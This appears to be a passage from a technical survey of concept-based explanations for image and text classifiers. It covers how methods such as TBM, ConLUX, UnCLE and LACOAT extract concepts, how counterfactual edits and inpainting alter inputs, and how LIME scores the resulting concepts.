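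In return, clustering activations gives users evidence about the network itself. A cluster shows that the network responds similarly to a group of regions, while a SAM mask shows only that a picture contains something with an outline. A cluster can also include regions from hundreds of pictures, whereas SAM does not link its masks for one photograph to its masks for the next.

Activations can also reveal concepts that have no outline, such as colours and materials. CE-FAM, Kuroki and Yamasaki's method, attaches a small network to a classifier's activation maps and trains it to imitate CLIP, a model that measures how well a phrase fits a picture. Users can then enter a phrase for such a concept and see where in the picture the classifier's activations reflect it. The maps are still rough. In tests with the ResNet-50 classifier on pictures with annotated regions, an average of 23% of a map's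 weight fell inside the correct region for objects, 17% for colours, 15% for materials and 7% for parts. The figure for parts is probably low partly because small regions are harder to hit.

Finding a concept in the activations doesn't prove that the classifier uses it. A network's activations may encode that a bus is yellow without this affecting its prediction of "bus". CE-FAM, HU-MCD and ConEx therefore measure a concept's effect on the class score separately from its presence, as do lifted methods.

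### What people see and what the model uses

A segmenter separate from the classifier divides a picture roughly as a person would. This makes the resulting concepts easy to recognise, but the classifier may have learned to divide pictures differently. Knab and colleagues concede that explanations that seem intuitive to users may not reflect how the model works.

Explanations based on SAM's segments are likely to miss texture. SAM can outline a zebra, but removing the zebra removes its stripes, shape and colour together. If the classifier responds only to stripes, the explanation will still be "zebra", and a reader will wrongly expect the same classification for a zebra-shaped silhouette. Style, such as the sepia tone in the LIME paper's example, is even harder to isolate. For backgrounds, SAM may well outline a lawn, but fog or a soft gradient of light has few clear edges to follow.

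It is unclear how often these gaps distort explanations in practice. In the closest test so far, Liu and colleagues removed randomly chosen concepts from UnCLE's list and found that UnCLE's faithfulness held up better than that of other concept-based methods. But SAM had found all the concepts they removed, so the test can't show what happens when the classifier relies on something SAM never proposes.

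Access to a model's internals doesn't remove the problem if people's expectations still determine which concepts are eligible. ConEx requires a concept to cover part of the object, so it would presumably exclude the water behind a heron, however much the network relied on it. Elisha and colleagues consider it an advantage to keep incidental backgrounds out of explanations, but someone who wants to know whether a classifier recognises herons or merely water needs that information.

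Users of a black-box model can run a partial check with a single query by switching off every concept at once. In the truck example, this gave a plain grey image and a probability of 0.05. If the classifier still predicts "pickup" with high confidence after all the segments are removed, some of its evidence must lie outside them or in the way the program filled the gaps. The check won't detect a reliance on texture, because removing a zebra's segment also removes its stripes.

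## Finding concepts in text

A film review has no outlines for a segmenter to follow, and *Gated Concept Adapters* (2026) describes useful text concepts as task-specific, context-dependent and hard to list in advance. ConLUX and UnCLE therefore prompt a language model for their text concepts. Both borrow from the Textual Bottleneck Model (TBM), which Ludan, Lyu and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Interpretable-by-Design Text Understanding with Iteratively Generated Concept Bottleneck*.

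TBM is a classifier and was not designed to explain other models. It scores a text on a list of concepts and predicts the label from those scores alone, so a user can read the explanation directly from the calculation. TBM is relevant to lifted methods because of how it gets this list.

### How TBM builds its list

GPT-4 proposes the concepts and scores the texts, and a linear model turns the scores into a prediction. The process usually starts with 250 labelled texts and an empty list, and runs for thirty rounds:

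1. The program looks for groups of texts that have similar concept scores but that the linear model predicts badly. It picks twenty texts from the worst groups. In the first round, when there are no scores yet, it picks at random.
2. It sends GPT-4 these texts with their labels, a description of the dataset, and the concepts it has accepted and rejected so far. The prompt asks for a new concept that helps to separate the labels.
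3. A second prompt asks GPT-4 to repair the proposal. One of the sample repairs replaces the leading question "Is the product expensive?" with a neutral question about how the reviewer describes the cost.
4. GPT-4 scores the texts on the new concept, and the program refits the linear model.
5. The program keeps the concept only if the model's performance on 100 randomly chosen training texts improves by more than a set threshold.

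Ludan and colleagues illustrate this with two restaurant reviews. Both praise the food and the atmosphere, but one complains about the limited menu and gives three stars, while the other praises the menu's variety and gives five. If the list contains only "Food Quality" and "Atmosphere", both reviews score (+1, +1) and the linear model gives them the same rating. Adding "Menu Variety" allows the model to rate them differently.

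With N concepts on the list, the predicted rating is

w₀ + w₁s₁ + … + w_N s_N,

where sᵢ is the review's score on concept i and the weights w are the same for every review. The weights show how much each concept matters across the dataset, and the products wᵢsᵢ show what it contributed to one prediction.

TBM averaged 89.6% accuracy on three sentiment datasets, close to the 90.0% achieved by a version of GPT-3.5 trained on the same task. A short list of concepts can therefore hold nearly all the information needed to predict sentiment. On a fake-news dataset, however, TBM reached only 75.5%, compared with 95.0% for GPT-3.5. Ludan and colleagues suggest that concepts in news depend on one another in ways a weighted sum cannot express. For example, whether a claim is true may depend on when someone made it.

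TBM is also expensive, because it makes more calls to GPT-4 as the number of concepts grows. *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (2024) points out that this restricted TBM to samples of 250 texts. The cost matters less to someone who wants to explain a single review.

### One concept written out in full

A TBM concept has six fields. The slightly condensed example below comes from TBM's prompt, where it shows GPT-4 the required format. Liu and colleagues reuse it in ConLUX's prompt.

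| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Name | Explicit language |
| Description | Offensive or vulgar wording, such as profanity, slurs and sexually explicit terms |
| Question | What is the nature of the language used in the text? |
| Possible answers | Explicit, strong, non-explicit, uncertain |
| Response guide | *Explicit*: has profanity, slurs or lewd wording. *Strong*: has nothing explicit, but some terms that viewers might find mature. *Non-explicit*: suits a general audience. *Uncertain*: the nature of the language is hard to determine. |
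| Scores | Explicit 2, strong 1, non-explicit −1, uncertain 0 |

The response guide makes the concept checkable because it describes how a person or a model should choose an answer. To score a text, GPT-4 first extracts snippets that support each answer, then weighs them against the guide. A reader who doubts a score can look at the snippets.

LIME and the other lifted methods need a yes-or-no test, but this concept has four possible answers. Liu and colleagues write only that they use the response guides to produce the concepts for each review. Their sample concepts read like single entries from such guides, for example that the characters are realistic and convincing, that the narrative is confusing, or that the plot takes minor risks but isn't truly original. The test would then check whether a review fits that one entry, and a 0 would cover every other answer. TBM's scores distinguish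 two cases that a yes-or-no test merges. For "build quality" in product reviews, a review that calls the product flimsy gets −1, and one that never mentions how well it is made gets 0.

### ConLUX's two prompts

In the 2024 version, Liu and colleagues first tell GPT-3.5 that it is an expert at writing film reviews and ask it which perspectives it can evaluate a film from. The prompt doesn't include the review they want to explain or any information about the classifier.

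The second prompt adapts the answer to the review. It contains the perspectives from the first step, the review, similar texts and their labels. It also includes instructions for GPT-3.5 to refine the concepts so that they can be used to classify these examples correctly, and to write them in TBM's format. GPT-3.5 returns a list of ten concepts.

ConLUX's procedure is much shorter than TBM's and has no equivalent of the fifth step, in which TBM discards concepts that don't improve its predictions. ConLUX lists the concepts that GPT-3.5 identifies as relevant.

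TBM makes one list of concepts for a whole dataset, while ConLUX makes one for each review. A list for one review can leave out the soundtrack if the reviewer never mentions it, which leaves room for topics the reviewer does mention. But the explanations of two reviews may then use different concepts, or different words for the same concept, which makes it harder to compare them and notice a pattern in the classifier's behaviour.

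UnCLE follows TBM more closely. Liu and colleagues adopted TBM's extraction settings for the 2026 version and used GPT-4o to extract concepts from film reviews and news articles.

### Concepts from a text classifier's activations

*Latent Concept-based Explanation of NLP Models* (Yu, Dalvi and colleagues, 2024) looks for concepts in the classifier's activations instead. Its method, LACOAT, relies on the fact that a network represents the same word differently in different contexts. For example, the activations for "trump" differ depending on whether it is a verb, a family name or part of the name of a tower.

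1. LACOAT runs the training texts through the classifier, records the activations for up to twenty occurrences of each word, and clusters them. For film reviews it makes 400 clusters. Each cluster is a concept.
2. For a new text, it uses the network's gradients to estimate how much each word influenced the prediction. It keeps the most influential words, which together account for half of the total.
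3. A small classifier assigns each of these words to a cluster.
4. ChatGPT receives the text and examples from the cluster, and describes what they have in common.

In the last layer of a sentiment classifier, the most influential token is usually an extra one that represents the whole text. The matching cluster then consists of entire sentences, and LACOAT shows the user five of them.

Yu and colleagues kept the prediction and the correct label out of ChatGPT's prompt to avoid biasing its description. In ConLUX, by contrast, the labels help determine which concepts GPT-3.5 proposes. LACOAT uses a language model only after the activations have determined the concept.

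Yu and colleagues trained two networks, XLM-R and RoBERTa, on identical data and gave them the same input. Both predicted the correct label, but the influential word belonged to a very different cluster in each network. XLM-R's cluster was large and mixed, with many words from finance and economics, while RoBERTa's was small and consisted mostly of units of measurement. ConLUX's first prompt can't reveal a difference like this because its content doesn't depend on the classifier.

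The disadvantage is that a cluster may have no describable theme. When BERT misclassified one negative review as positive, the sentences from the matching cluster expressed mixed feelings, and ChatGPT found no clear relation between them. Yu and colleagues see the lack of a clear theme as a useful sign that the prediction may be wrong. The warning is reasonable, but the user learns little from it about what caused the error.

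Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery*, try to make learned concepts easier to describe. Like TBM, their system, ECO-Concept, is a new classifier and can't explain an existing one. It learns twenty concepts, which compete for each word of the text. If A(m, l) is the attention that concept m pays to word l, the concept's total activation is

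tₘ = A(m, 1) + A(m, 2) + … + A(m, L)

for a text of L words. The classifier predicts the label from a weighted sum of these totals.

After a first round of training, GPT-4o summarises what the highlighted words have in common across ten texts in which a concept is especially active. GPT-4o-mini then uses the summary to mark matching words in other texts. Further training reduces any difference between these marks and the network's attention, with more weight on the concepts that matter most for the predictions. If GPT-4o finds no meaning in a concept, training pushes the concept's attention towards zero.

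Sun and colleagues compared the result with three other methods that find text concepts without annotations. Cockatiel and Concept-Shap extract concepts from a trained classifier's activations, while ProtoTEx classifies texts by how close they are to learned examples. The table gives the share of concepts with a clear meaning and the share distinct from the others. The ranges run from the worst to the best of seven datasets.

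| Method | Clear meaning, film reviews | Clear meaning, all datasets | Distinct, film reviews | Distinct, all datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECO-Concept | 65% | 60–85% | 65% | 50–75% |
| Cockatiel | 35% | 35–65% | 40% | 35–65% |
| Concept-Shap | 40% | 25–80% | 30% | 15–40% |
| ProtoTEx | 25% | 20–45% | 25% | 25–50% |

These figures probably overstate ECO-Concept's performance, because they rely on a language model's judgement and Sun and colleagues had trained the system to score well with language models. However, people also rated its concepts as easier to understand. About a third of its concepts for film reviews still had no clear meaning. Prompted concepts rarely have this problem because they start out as descriptions.

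*Towards Achieving Concept Completeness for Textual Concept Bottleneck Models*, by Bhan, Choho and colleagues, uses a small language model to label concepts, so it doesn't need a large one. It adds important, identifiable concepts one at a time until the list is as complete as possible. This method, too, builds a new classifier.

### The extractor describes the task, not the classifier

GPT-3.5's answer to ConLUX's first prompt reflects how people write about films, so it would presumably include plot, acting and originality whether the black box was BERT, Llama 3.1 or a model that used none of these concepts. The scoring step can still show that a proposed concept has no effect, but it can't add one that GPT-3.5 left out.

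Segmenters also miss some concepts, such as texture and fog in the earlier examples. But the segments and the areas between them cover every pixel of a picture. A list of topics has no such remainder, so a user can't see how much of the review it misses.

### Labels in the prompt

Adding labelled examples directs the extractor towards concepts that predict the label. If reviewers who praise the acting nearly always like the film, GPT-3.5 may well propose "the acting is convincing", even if the classifier ignores every sentence about actors. The scoring step should give such a concept a low score, which limits the harm, but the concept still takes up one of ten places.

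A concept that restates the label is a bigger problem. For example, "The reviewer enjoyed the film" fits ConLUX's definition of a concept and would predict the output of any competent sentiment classifier, but a user would learn almost nothing from it about how the classifier works. Ludan and colleagues call this leakage. Three of them inspected TBM's concepts for six datasets and judged that 15% leaked the label.

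Selecting concepts by performance encourages leakage, where a concept restates the label. Ludan and colleagues ran TBM five times on the same restaurant reviews. The mean squared error of the predicted star ratings was 0.29 and 0.36 in the two best runs and between 0.43 and 0.48 in the others. Both of the best runs had concepts that leaked the label, such as "Overall Restaurant Quality" and "Dining Experience". A faithfulness test that scores an explanation by how well it predicts the classifier's output is likely to favour such concepts too. Liu and colleagues don't report how many of the concepts in ConLUX or UnCLE restate the label, which makes their faithfulness scores for text harder to interpret.

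Labels can also help, because they may expose shortcuts that nobody would think of when asked about the task in general. In SNLI, one of TBM's datasets, the task is to decide whether the second of two sentences follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. TBM found concepts such as "Hypothesis Truthfulness", which concern only one of the two sentences. Researchers already knew about this flaw in SNLI, which lets a model guess the answer from one sentence alone.

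Explainers might improve if they showed the extractor the black box's predictions instead of the correct labels. ConLUX prompts for concepts that classify the examples correctly, which suggests that it uses the dataset's labels. With the black box's predictions, the extractor would search for differences between texts that the model classifies differently, including the texts it gets wrong. For the newsgroup classifier in the LIME paper, it might pick out the message headers. This would require one extra query per example, far fewer than the 1,000 samples that LIME usually draws. Using predictions wouldn't prevent leakage, since "the reviewer enjoyed the film" predicts a good classifier's output as well as it predicts the labels.

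### Overlapping topics and changing lists

Redundancy was the most common fault in the inspection of TBM's concepts, at 25%. For example, the list of accepted concepts in a sample prompt for the fake-news dataset contained both "Misleading Information" and "Misleading Language", as well as both "Non-credible Sources" and "Unverified Sources". Although the prompt also listed "Misleading Headlines" as a rejected concept and included an instruction to avoid similar ones, the next concept from GPT-4 was "Misleading Information in the Title".

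Such overlap gives a lifted method more concept vectors that hardly any text can fit, and the method may split the credit for a single effect among the overlapping concepts.

The list can also change from run to run. In the five runs on restaurant reviews, most lists included menu variety, food quality, service, ambience and the reviewer's expectations, which were among the most important concepts. The less important ones varied more. When Ludan and colleagues repeated this with only 50 training texts, performance began to fall after about five concepts. One of these runs produced "Menu Misrepresentation", which appeared in none of the five larger runs. ConLUX refines its list using one review and some similar texts, so it may be prone to equally narrow concepts. Liu and colleagues tested different wordings of the prompt for rewriting texts, but report no such test of the prompts for extracting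 concepts.

These counts are for GPT-4 in 2023, and newer models may well repeat themselves less. The 2025 figures from Sun and colleagues measure similar faults, but in concepts learned by a network rather than proposed by a language model.

### Whether the text has the concept at all

A lifted method assumes that the original text contains every concept on its list. The language model that proposes the concepts usually also judges whether the text contains them. Sun and colleagues object that TBM relies on a model that is itself a black box to identify the concepts in a text.

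Ludan and colleagues checked GPT-4's judgements by asking students from a graduate AI course the same questions. For the median concept, GPT-4 gave the same answer as the students 89% of the time on restaurant reviews, but only 55% of the time on the fake-news dataset. Some of the fake-news concepts can't be judged from the text alone. For "Fact Checking", for example, GPT-4 judged that articles could be fact-checked although it had no outside sources to consult.

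In the 2026 paper, Liu and colleagues cite this work as having verified that GPT-based models can extract good text concepts and judge whether a text has them. Its results support that claim for restaurant reviews, and probably for film reviews, but not for news. Liu and colleagues use GPT-4o for both tasks on film reviews and on the same fake-news dataset. GPT-4o may do better than the older model Ludan and colleagues tested, but Liu and colleagues didn't compare its judgements with people's.

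Prompts can also introduce loose judgements. In a worked example for the model that rewrites reviews, Liu and colleagues use a sentence that praises "the real issues tucked between the silly and crude storyline". The example treats "real issues" as evidence that the characters are realistic, although the sentence doesn't mention characters. If an extractor judges reviews this loosely, an explanation can give weight to believable characters in a review that is only about the plot.

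## Adding and removing a concept in the input

Once an extractor has listed an input's concepts, a lifted method needs versions of the input in which some of them are missing. In 2024, Liu and colleagues masked the unwanted objects in a picture. In the 2026 version of the method, a generative model paints something else in their place. For text inputs, a language model writes a new text. All three techniques change more than the concept, and the other changes also affect the black box's output.

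### Covering an object with grey

Masking is fast and leaves every pixel outside the mask unchanged. However, an image classifier is trained on photographs, which rarely contain flat grey patches, so masked images are off-distribution, meaning unlike the training examples. The classifier still returns probabilities for them, but it was not trained to make those probabilities sensible.

*Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* (Agarwal and Nguyen, 2019) is an early study of the problem. In one of its examples, a classifier gives the label "freight car" a probability of 0.832. A grey square over part of the car lowers it to 0.391. In another sample, LIME leaves the car in the picture but greys out patches of the background, and the probability drops to 0.003. This larger drop is more likely to mean that the classifier fails on the patchwork as a whole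 than that the background matters far more than the car.

The failures often fall on the same few labels. Agarwal and Nguyen ran LIME on 200 photographs, with 500 masked samples each, and recorded the classifier's top label for every sample. About 20.5% of the 100,000 samples received one of just three of the 1,000 possible labels: jigsaw puzzle, maze, and hen-of-the-wood (a mushroom). The grey patches make the masked photographs look somewhat like jigsaw puzzles.

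This makes the explanation unreliable because LIME fits its weights to differences in score between samples. If nearly every sample scores close to zero whichever patches are missing, there is little difference to fit, and the weights depend on which samples LIME happened to draw. For a photograph of a kuvasz, a white dog, almost all of LIME's grey samples scored near zero, and five runs with different random seeds highlighted different parts of the picture.

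Masking whole objects probably causes less of this than masking fifty superpixels, because it leaves a few large holes instead of many small ones. But each hole keeps the shape of the object that was removed. Agarwal and Nguyen cut the bird out of each of 1,000 photographs, filled its outline in four ways and classified the results with the Inception-v3 network.

| Content of the bird's outline | Photographs that Inception-v3 still labelled correctly |
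|---|---|
| The bird, unaltered | 92.3% |
| A blurred copy of the bird | 26.4% |
| Flat grey | 13.3% |
| Background painted in by a generative model | 8.9% |
| Random noise | 4.4% |

In Agarwal and Nguyen's summary, blurred or greyed objects remain three times as recognisable as painted-over ones. That holds for blurring, but the ratio for grey is only 1.5. The table is not a reliable ranking of the methods. Noise gives the lowest accuracy but also the least natural pictures, so it may disrupt the classifier instead of removing the bird cleanly. Some of the remaining 8.9% may also be legitimate, since a shoreline or a bird feeder is real evidence about which bird was there.

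### Painting something else into the hole

An inpainter is a generative model that fills a hole in a picture with plausible content. Agarwal and Nguyen replaced the grey fill in LIME with an inpainter called DeepFill-v1 and changed nothing else. In the kuvasz photograph, the inpainted samples kept a high probability unless the dog's eye was missing, and all five runs highlighted the eye.

The same gain in stability appeared across 1,000 photographs. Agarwal and Nguyen ran LIME with and without the inpainter five times on each photograph, with 500 new samples per run, and compared the resulting heat maps on three measures of similarity. The version with the inpainter was more consistent on all three. Its lead roughly tripled when they cut the pictures into 150 superpixels instead of 50, which meant that 500 samples covered a smaller share of the combinations. Plain LIME was still more stable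 on many pictures of birds and medium-sized objects. Gains in accuracy were smaller. With the inpainter, the error in locating the main object fell from 28.05% to 26.55% and the deletion test also improved, but the two versions were about level on a third measure.

DeepFill-v1 also failed to generate a clean background around an object. It had learned to fill a hole from its surroundings, so it could replace a bird with more sky. But when Agarwal and Nguyen gave it only the bird, it produced scenery with feathers and beaks in it. Lifted methods often need this kind of image. If each concept is off in half of the samples, a typical sample is missing about half of the listed objects, and some samples keep a single object and need a whole new scene around it.

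Small holes cause the opposite problem, because a good inpainter may restore what was removed. When DeepFill-v1 filled the area that the grey square had covered on the freight car, it completed the car, which made the picture more natural but brought back the removed part. If this happens to a concept that is part of an object, such as a car's door, the explanation would give the door a score near zero whether or not the classifier relies on it.

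UnCLE uses a newer model, Blended Latent Diffusion, which edits the area under a mask according to a text instruction. The model starts with random noise inside the mask in a compressed version of the picture. It removes the noise in many small steps, restoring the original content outside the mask at each step. This helps the new content fit its surroundings, which stay nearly unchanged. The model has learned from a far wider range of pictures than DeepFill-v1, so it should fill in missing backgrounds better.

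Even a realistic fill is not neutral. In the invented truck photograph, the classifier needed the truck plus either the house or the grass, and the truck alone on grey scored 0.40. A diffusion model has to paint some surroundings for the truck, perhaps a road or a car park, and these may serve the classifier as well as the grass did. If the score then stays at 0.80, the explanation will assign no importance to the house or the grass, and will hide the classifier's need for some kind of surroundings. The grey fill revealed that need, but it made the picture unnatural. A diffusion fill is better for learning how the classifier treats scenes without a house, and a grey fill for learning how much it can do with the truck's pixels.

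### Writing a new text

Texts with masked words are also off-distribution, but a language model can write fluent text instead. How close that text stays to the original depends on the instructions given to the model. Liu and colleagues include the instructions they used in their paper.

The prompt first asks for "a sentence similar to a given sentence" that satisfies certain concepts. It describes the dataset and asks the language model to think about how the sentence will satisfy each concept before writing it. It then gives two worked examples, asks for a single sentence of 5 to 20 words, and ends with a place for the list of concepts. It seems to have no place for the "given sentence" or for the concepts that the new sentence should lack. The program may supply the original sentence in some way that the printed version omits, but one worked example also goes straight from four concepts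 to an answer, without an original sentence.

If the program uses the prompt as printed, the original review affects the new sentences only through its list of concepts. Suppose two reviews mention the same ten concepts in different words, and the classifier labels one positive and the other negative. Both reviews get the same kind of artificial sentences, so LIME fits the same weights for both, apart from sampling error. Those weights describe how the classifier treats short sentences about the ten concepts. This may be useful, but it is less local than an explanation from the original methods, where every sample is the user's own text with pieces missing.

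The prompt also limits each generated sentence to 20 words, while the film reviews in the 2024 experiments often run to 200 or more. A classifier may well treat such a short sentence differently from a long review that covers both strengths and weaknesses. The limit also leaves little room when most concepts are on, since ten concepts would get two words each. The prompt's own worked example includes only four concepts and is already over the limit at 29 words.

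The language model isn't told to leave out absent concepts, so a zero in a concept vector doesn't guarantee that the generated sentence lacks that concept. Suppose a vector keeps "the plot is passable" and switches off "the visuals are stunning". The language model receives only the first. It will probably write about the plot alone, but it could add a remark about the photography, since people who write about films often do. If that remark praises the visuals, the learning step would still treat the concept as absent.

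### How often the edits do what was asked

For the 2026 version, Liu and colleagues checked their edits. They took 250 sentences from each of four datasets and rewrote each sentence ten times, for 10,000 rewrites in all. With DeepSeek-V3, a large language model, between 94.7% and 98.1% of the rewrites met the request, depending on the dataset. For pictures from COCO, a collection of everyday photographs with outlined and labelled objects, the figure was 98.1%.

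At these high rates, between 19 and 53 of every 1,000 samples would have a wrong concept vector. If the errors were spread randomly, they would only add a little noise to the scores. But the same average could also come from a few concepts that fail most of the time and others that almost never fail. The scores of those few concepts would then be wrong in every explanation that contains them.

On two of the four datasets, GPT-4o both proposed the concepts and checked the rewrites for them. If it applies a concept loosely when proposing it, it will probably do the same when checking, and the check will miss the error. This is a bigger concern for news than for film reviews, because GPT-4 and the students often disagreed about news concepts in Ludan and colleagues' comparison.

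More important, the check covers only whether the requested concepts came out right, not whether everything else stayed the same. A program could score 100% even if it ignored the review and returned a stock sentence for each list of concepts, or if it wrote in an angrier tone whenever it removed a compliment.

### What else changes when people edit a text

*CEBaB* (Abraham, D'Oosterlinck et al., 2022) gives an idea of how large such side effects are. Its dataset starts from 2,299 restaurant reviews on the booking site OpenTable. The researchers paid people to change what a review expressed about one aspect (food, service, ambiance or noise) and keep everything else the same. An edit could make the aspect positive, make it negative, or remove any opinion of it. With the edits, the dataset has 15,089 texts. Five people then judged every aspect of each text, including those the editor was supposed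 to leave alone, and five people rated the whole text from one to five stars.

In 99% of the edits, most judges agreed that the target aspect had changed as requested. This figure corresponds to the success rates for UnCLE. Because the judges also labelled the other aspects, Abraham and colleagues could select pairs of texts from the same review that differ in the label of exactly one aspect. There are nearly 9,800 such pairs.

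Even these pairs sometimes change more than the requested concept. In one pair, "We hated our afternoon at Shorebreak!" becomes "We loved our afternoon at Shorebreak!" The judges labeled the ambiance negative in the first text and unclear in the second, and the other aspect labels are the same. According to the labels, the edit only removed an opinion about the ambiance. But it reversed the reviewer's whole verdict, and the overall rating went from one star to five. Another editor replaced a remark that the place is "a HOTEL restaurant" with a complaint that it is extremely loud, which made the requested change but also removed the mention of the hotel. Both edits would pass a test of whether the requested concept is right.

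People also carry out the same request differently. In 176 pairs of edits, both edits started from the same review and had the same goal. In most pairs, the two final ratings were within one star of each other, a difference that Abraham and colleagues regard as noise without a major effect on the final rating. Still, a single edit gives only a rough estimate of an effect smaller than one star.

CEBaB also quantifies the ambiguity of a zero in a concept vector. To measure an aspect's effect on a classifier f, Abraham and colleagues compute f(x′) − f(x) for each pair of texts, where x′ is the edited text, and average over all pairs with the same change. The table gives the averages for a BERT model that predicts star ratings.

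| Aspect | From positive to negative | From positive to no opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Food | −1.90 stars | −0.82 stars |
| Service | −1.42 stars | −0.45 stars |
| Ambiance | −1.27 stars | −0.50 stars |
| Noise | −0.75 stars | −0.23 stars |

The edits in both columns switch off "the food is good" or "the service is good", but reversing the opinion has an effect two to three times as large as dropping it. If the request allows a language model to do either, a concept's score depends partly on which edit the model makes, and this may vary between concepts. Scores for food and service would then not be comparable, even though every rewrite met the request.

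Abraham and colleagues built CEBaB to test explanation methods against these measured effects. Most of the methods they tried did no better than a crude baseline. The baseline predicts the effect of an edit by finding another real review with the aspect labels the edited review would have, and using the classifier's output on that review. It succeeds because the classifier is run on real text with the right concepts, even though the text describes a different meal.

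### Telling the language model what to leave alone

Hiring people to edit every input is too expensive for routine explanations. *Faithful Explanations of Black-box NLP Models Using LLM-generated Counterfactuals* (Gat, Calderon and colleagues, 2023) uses a language model instead. Unlike the prompt for ConLUX and UnCLE, its prompt starts from the original text and specifies which concepts must stay the same as well as which one must change.

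The user decides what to hold fixed by drawing a causal graph, a diagram of which concepts influence which others. Suppose expensive restaurants tend to have both better food and better service. Reviews that praise the food will then often praise the service too, and a language model trained on many reviews may make a review more positive about the service when asked only to make it more positive about the food. Service is a confounder, a factor that is correlated with the concept and also affects the rating, so the prompt should hold it fixed.

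Other concepts should be allowed to change. If the food gets worse, the reviewer may also complain about poor value for money, and that complaint is part of the food's effect on the review. A concept that passes on an effect in this way is called a mediator. Letting it change gives the food's total effect on the rating, while holding it fixed gives only the direct effect.

In a lifted method, this choice depends on the list of concepts rather than on a graph. Each concept vector sets every listed concept separately, so "poor value" stays fixed if it is on the list and may change if it isn't. The score for food can therefore change when the extractor adds another concept, even though the review and the classifier are the same.

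Gat and colleagues set a modest standard for explanations called order-faithfulness. If an explanation ranks one change above another, the first must have the larger average effect on the model's output, whatever the sizes of the scores. They prove that explanations from approximate counterfactuals always meet this standard if the model's expected output is the same for the edited texts as for true counterfactuals. Any method that only analyses observed texts fails it in some cases. This result supports careful editing as a strategy, but it doesn't guarantee that a given language model's edits will meet the condition.

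The experimental support is more direct. On CEBaB, Gat and colleagues estimated the effects of 24 changes on five models, two of them language models with billions of parameters. Language-model edits were strong explainers there. Averaging over several edits of the same text also improved every method they tested:

estimated effect = (1/K) Σₖ [f(x′ₖ) − f(x)],

where x′₁ to x′_K are K edits that all carry out the same request. UnCLE and ConLUX could borrow this by writing several texts for each concept vector. Averaging removes the accidents of a single edit but not a habit that all the edits share, such as an angrier tone.

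A small change to the prompt for texts would bring lifted methods closer to this practice. The prompt could include the original review, list what to keep and what to remove, and specify whether removing means dropping the topic or reversing the opinion. In Abraham and colleagues' toy review, "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter", dropping the food would leave the decor and the rude waiter in the reviewer's own words. The new prompt would restore the original sense of "local", but it wouldn't help much where one sentence expresses two concepts, and the language model could accidentally alter more in a longer review.

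*LIBERTy* (Toker, Calderon and colleagues, 2026), a successor to CEBaB, criticizes its use of human-written counterfactuals as the standard of truth, calling them costly and an imperfect proxy for real ones. The Shorebreak pair suggests why they are imperfect, since nobody can know what the reviewer would have written after a different afternoon. LIBERTy instead specifies in advance how to generate its texts, using a structural causal model, which is a causal graph with exact rules for how each variable depends on the others. When the researchers change one concept, the rules carry the change to everything that depends on it, and a language model writes the resulting text. Because the researchers wrote the rules, they know what should have changed.

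The drawbacks are that the texts are artificial and that the last step again depends on a language model's writing. Still, Toker and colleagues found substantial room for improvement in a wide range of explanation methods across five models. They also found that proprietary language models were much less sensitive to demographic concepts than other models were, probably because their developers had trained them to be. An edit that fails to change the concept would also produce little change in the model's output, so a finding like this requires evidence that the edits work.

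### Running time

Generating inputs takes longer than masking them. In the 2026 version, Liu and colleagues report that explaining an image takes 2.35 seconds with plain LIME and 12.31 seconds with lifted LIME. Lifting Anchors increases the time from 3.75 to 7.67 seconds. All of these times are short enough for a user who wants to examine a single prediction.

The time reported for LIME is surprisingly low, however. Liu and colleagues list 1,000 generated pictures for it, which works out to 12 milliseconds per picture, including classification. In 2019, DeepFill-v1 needed 0.2 seconds per picture on one graphics processor, or 200 seconds for 1,000. Hardware has improved since then, but a diffusion model is normally slower than an inpainter of that kind because it runs its network many times for each picture. The figures for Anchors are also hard to reconcile with those for LIME, because Anchors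 used only 71 pictures in 7.67 seconds, or 108 milliseconds per picture, which is nine times as long.

The two results would be consistent if most of the time were fixed, whatever the number of pictures. A start-up time of about 7.3 seconds plus 5 milliseconds per picture gives both totals. A program would behave like this if it generated a few fills, perhaps one for each object, and then pasted them together to make the samples. It might also generate each distinct combination once and reuse it, since a photograph with six objects has only 64 combinations. Liu and colleagues don't explain how they batch or store the pictures, so this is a guess.

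If the guess about pasting is right, there are effectively fewer independent samples than the number drawn. A fill for the house that was painted while the truck stood in front of it would be reused in pictures without the truck. If a fill happened to contain something the classifier reacts to, it would affect every sample in which the house is missing, and drawing more samples would not average the effect away.

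Reuse saves less work with texts, because a language model can't assemble a fluent review from fragments written for other combinations. It can reuse a text only when the same vector comes up again. Gat and colleagues propose a faster method, which uses a language model only to help train a search system. For a new text, the system searches a collection for texts that match it in everything but the concept in question. This is up to 1,000 times faster than generating new texts, and it outperformed the earlier matching methods on CEBaB, including the crude baseline. But it needs a large collection of texts with known concepts, which ConLUX and UnCLE don't have when they generate a new list of concepts for each review.

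## Scoring concepts with LIME and Kernel SHAP

Rendering each concept vector and running the black box on the result produces a table like the one for the truck photograph. LIME and Kernel SHAP both reduce this table to an attribution, which gives each concept one score. Both methods average a concept's effect over the different settings, but they weight the table's rows differently, so their scores differ.

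### LIME's weighted fit

LIME fits a surrogate, a simple model that imitates the black box near one input. The surrogate is a weighted sum:

g(b) = w₀ + w₁b₁ + … + w_d b_d,

where bᵢ is 1 if concept i is on and 0 if it is off. LIME looks for the weights that minimise

Σ π(b) [f(c(b)) − g(b)]² + Ω(g),

where the sum runs over the sampled concept vectors. The square bracket holds the surrogate's error on one rendered input, and π(b) determines how much that error counts. Ribeiro and colleagues use

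π(b) = exp(−D²/σ²),

where D is the distance between the original input and the changed one, and σ is a width that the user chooses. Errors on inputs close to the original count most.

The term Ω(g) keeps the explanation short by ruling out any surrogate with more than K nonzero weights. Finding the best K units would take too long, so LIME first picks K units with the lasso, a regression that sets weak weights to zero, and then refits their weights by ordinary least squares. The image examples in the LIME paper use K = 10. A list of ten concepts already meets that limit, so a lifted version can skip the selection.

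If all eight rows of the truck table count equally, least squares gives the truck a weight of 0.625, the house 0.175 and the grass 0.15, with a constant w₀ of −0.05. Since the table contains every combination of objects, each weight is the average probability with the object minus the average without it. For the truck, that is 0.7375 − 0.1125 = 0.625.

This surrogate matches the classifier's 0.90 for the full photograph. For the truck alone, it predicts −0.05 + 0.625 = 0.575, but the classifier gave 0.40. The threshold is 0.5, so a reader who trusted the scores would wrongly expect the classifier to label this picture "pickup". A weighted sum adds the same amount for the house whether or not the grass is there, so it can't express that the classifier labels the truck "pickup" only when the house or the grass is also present.

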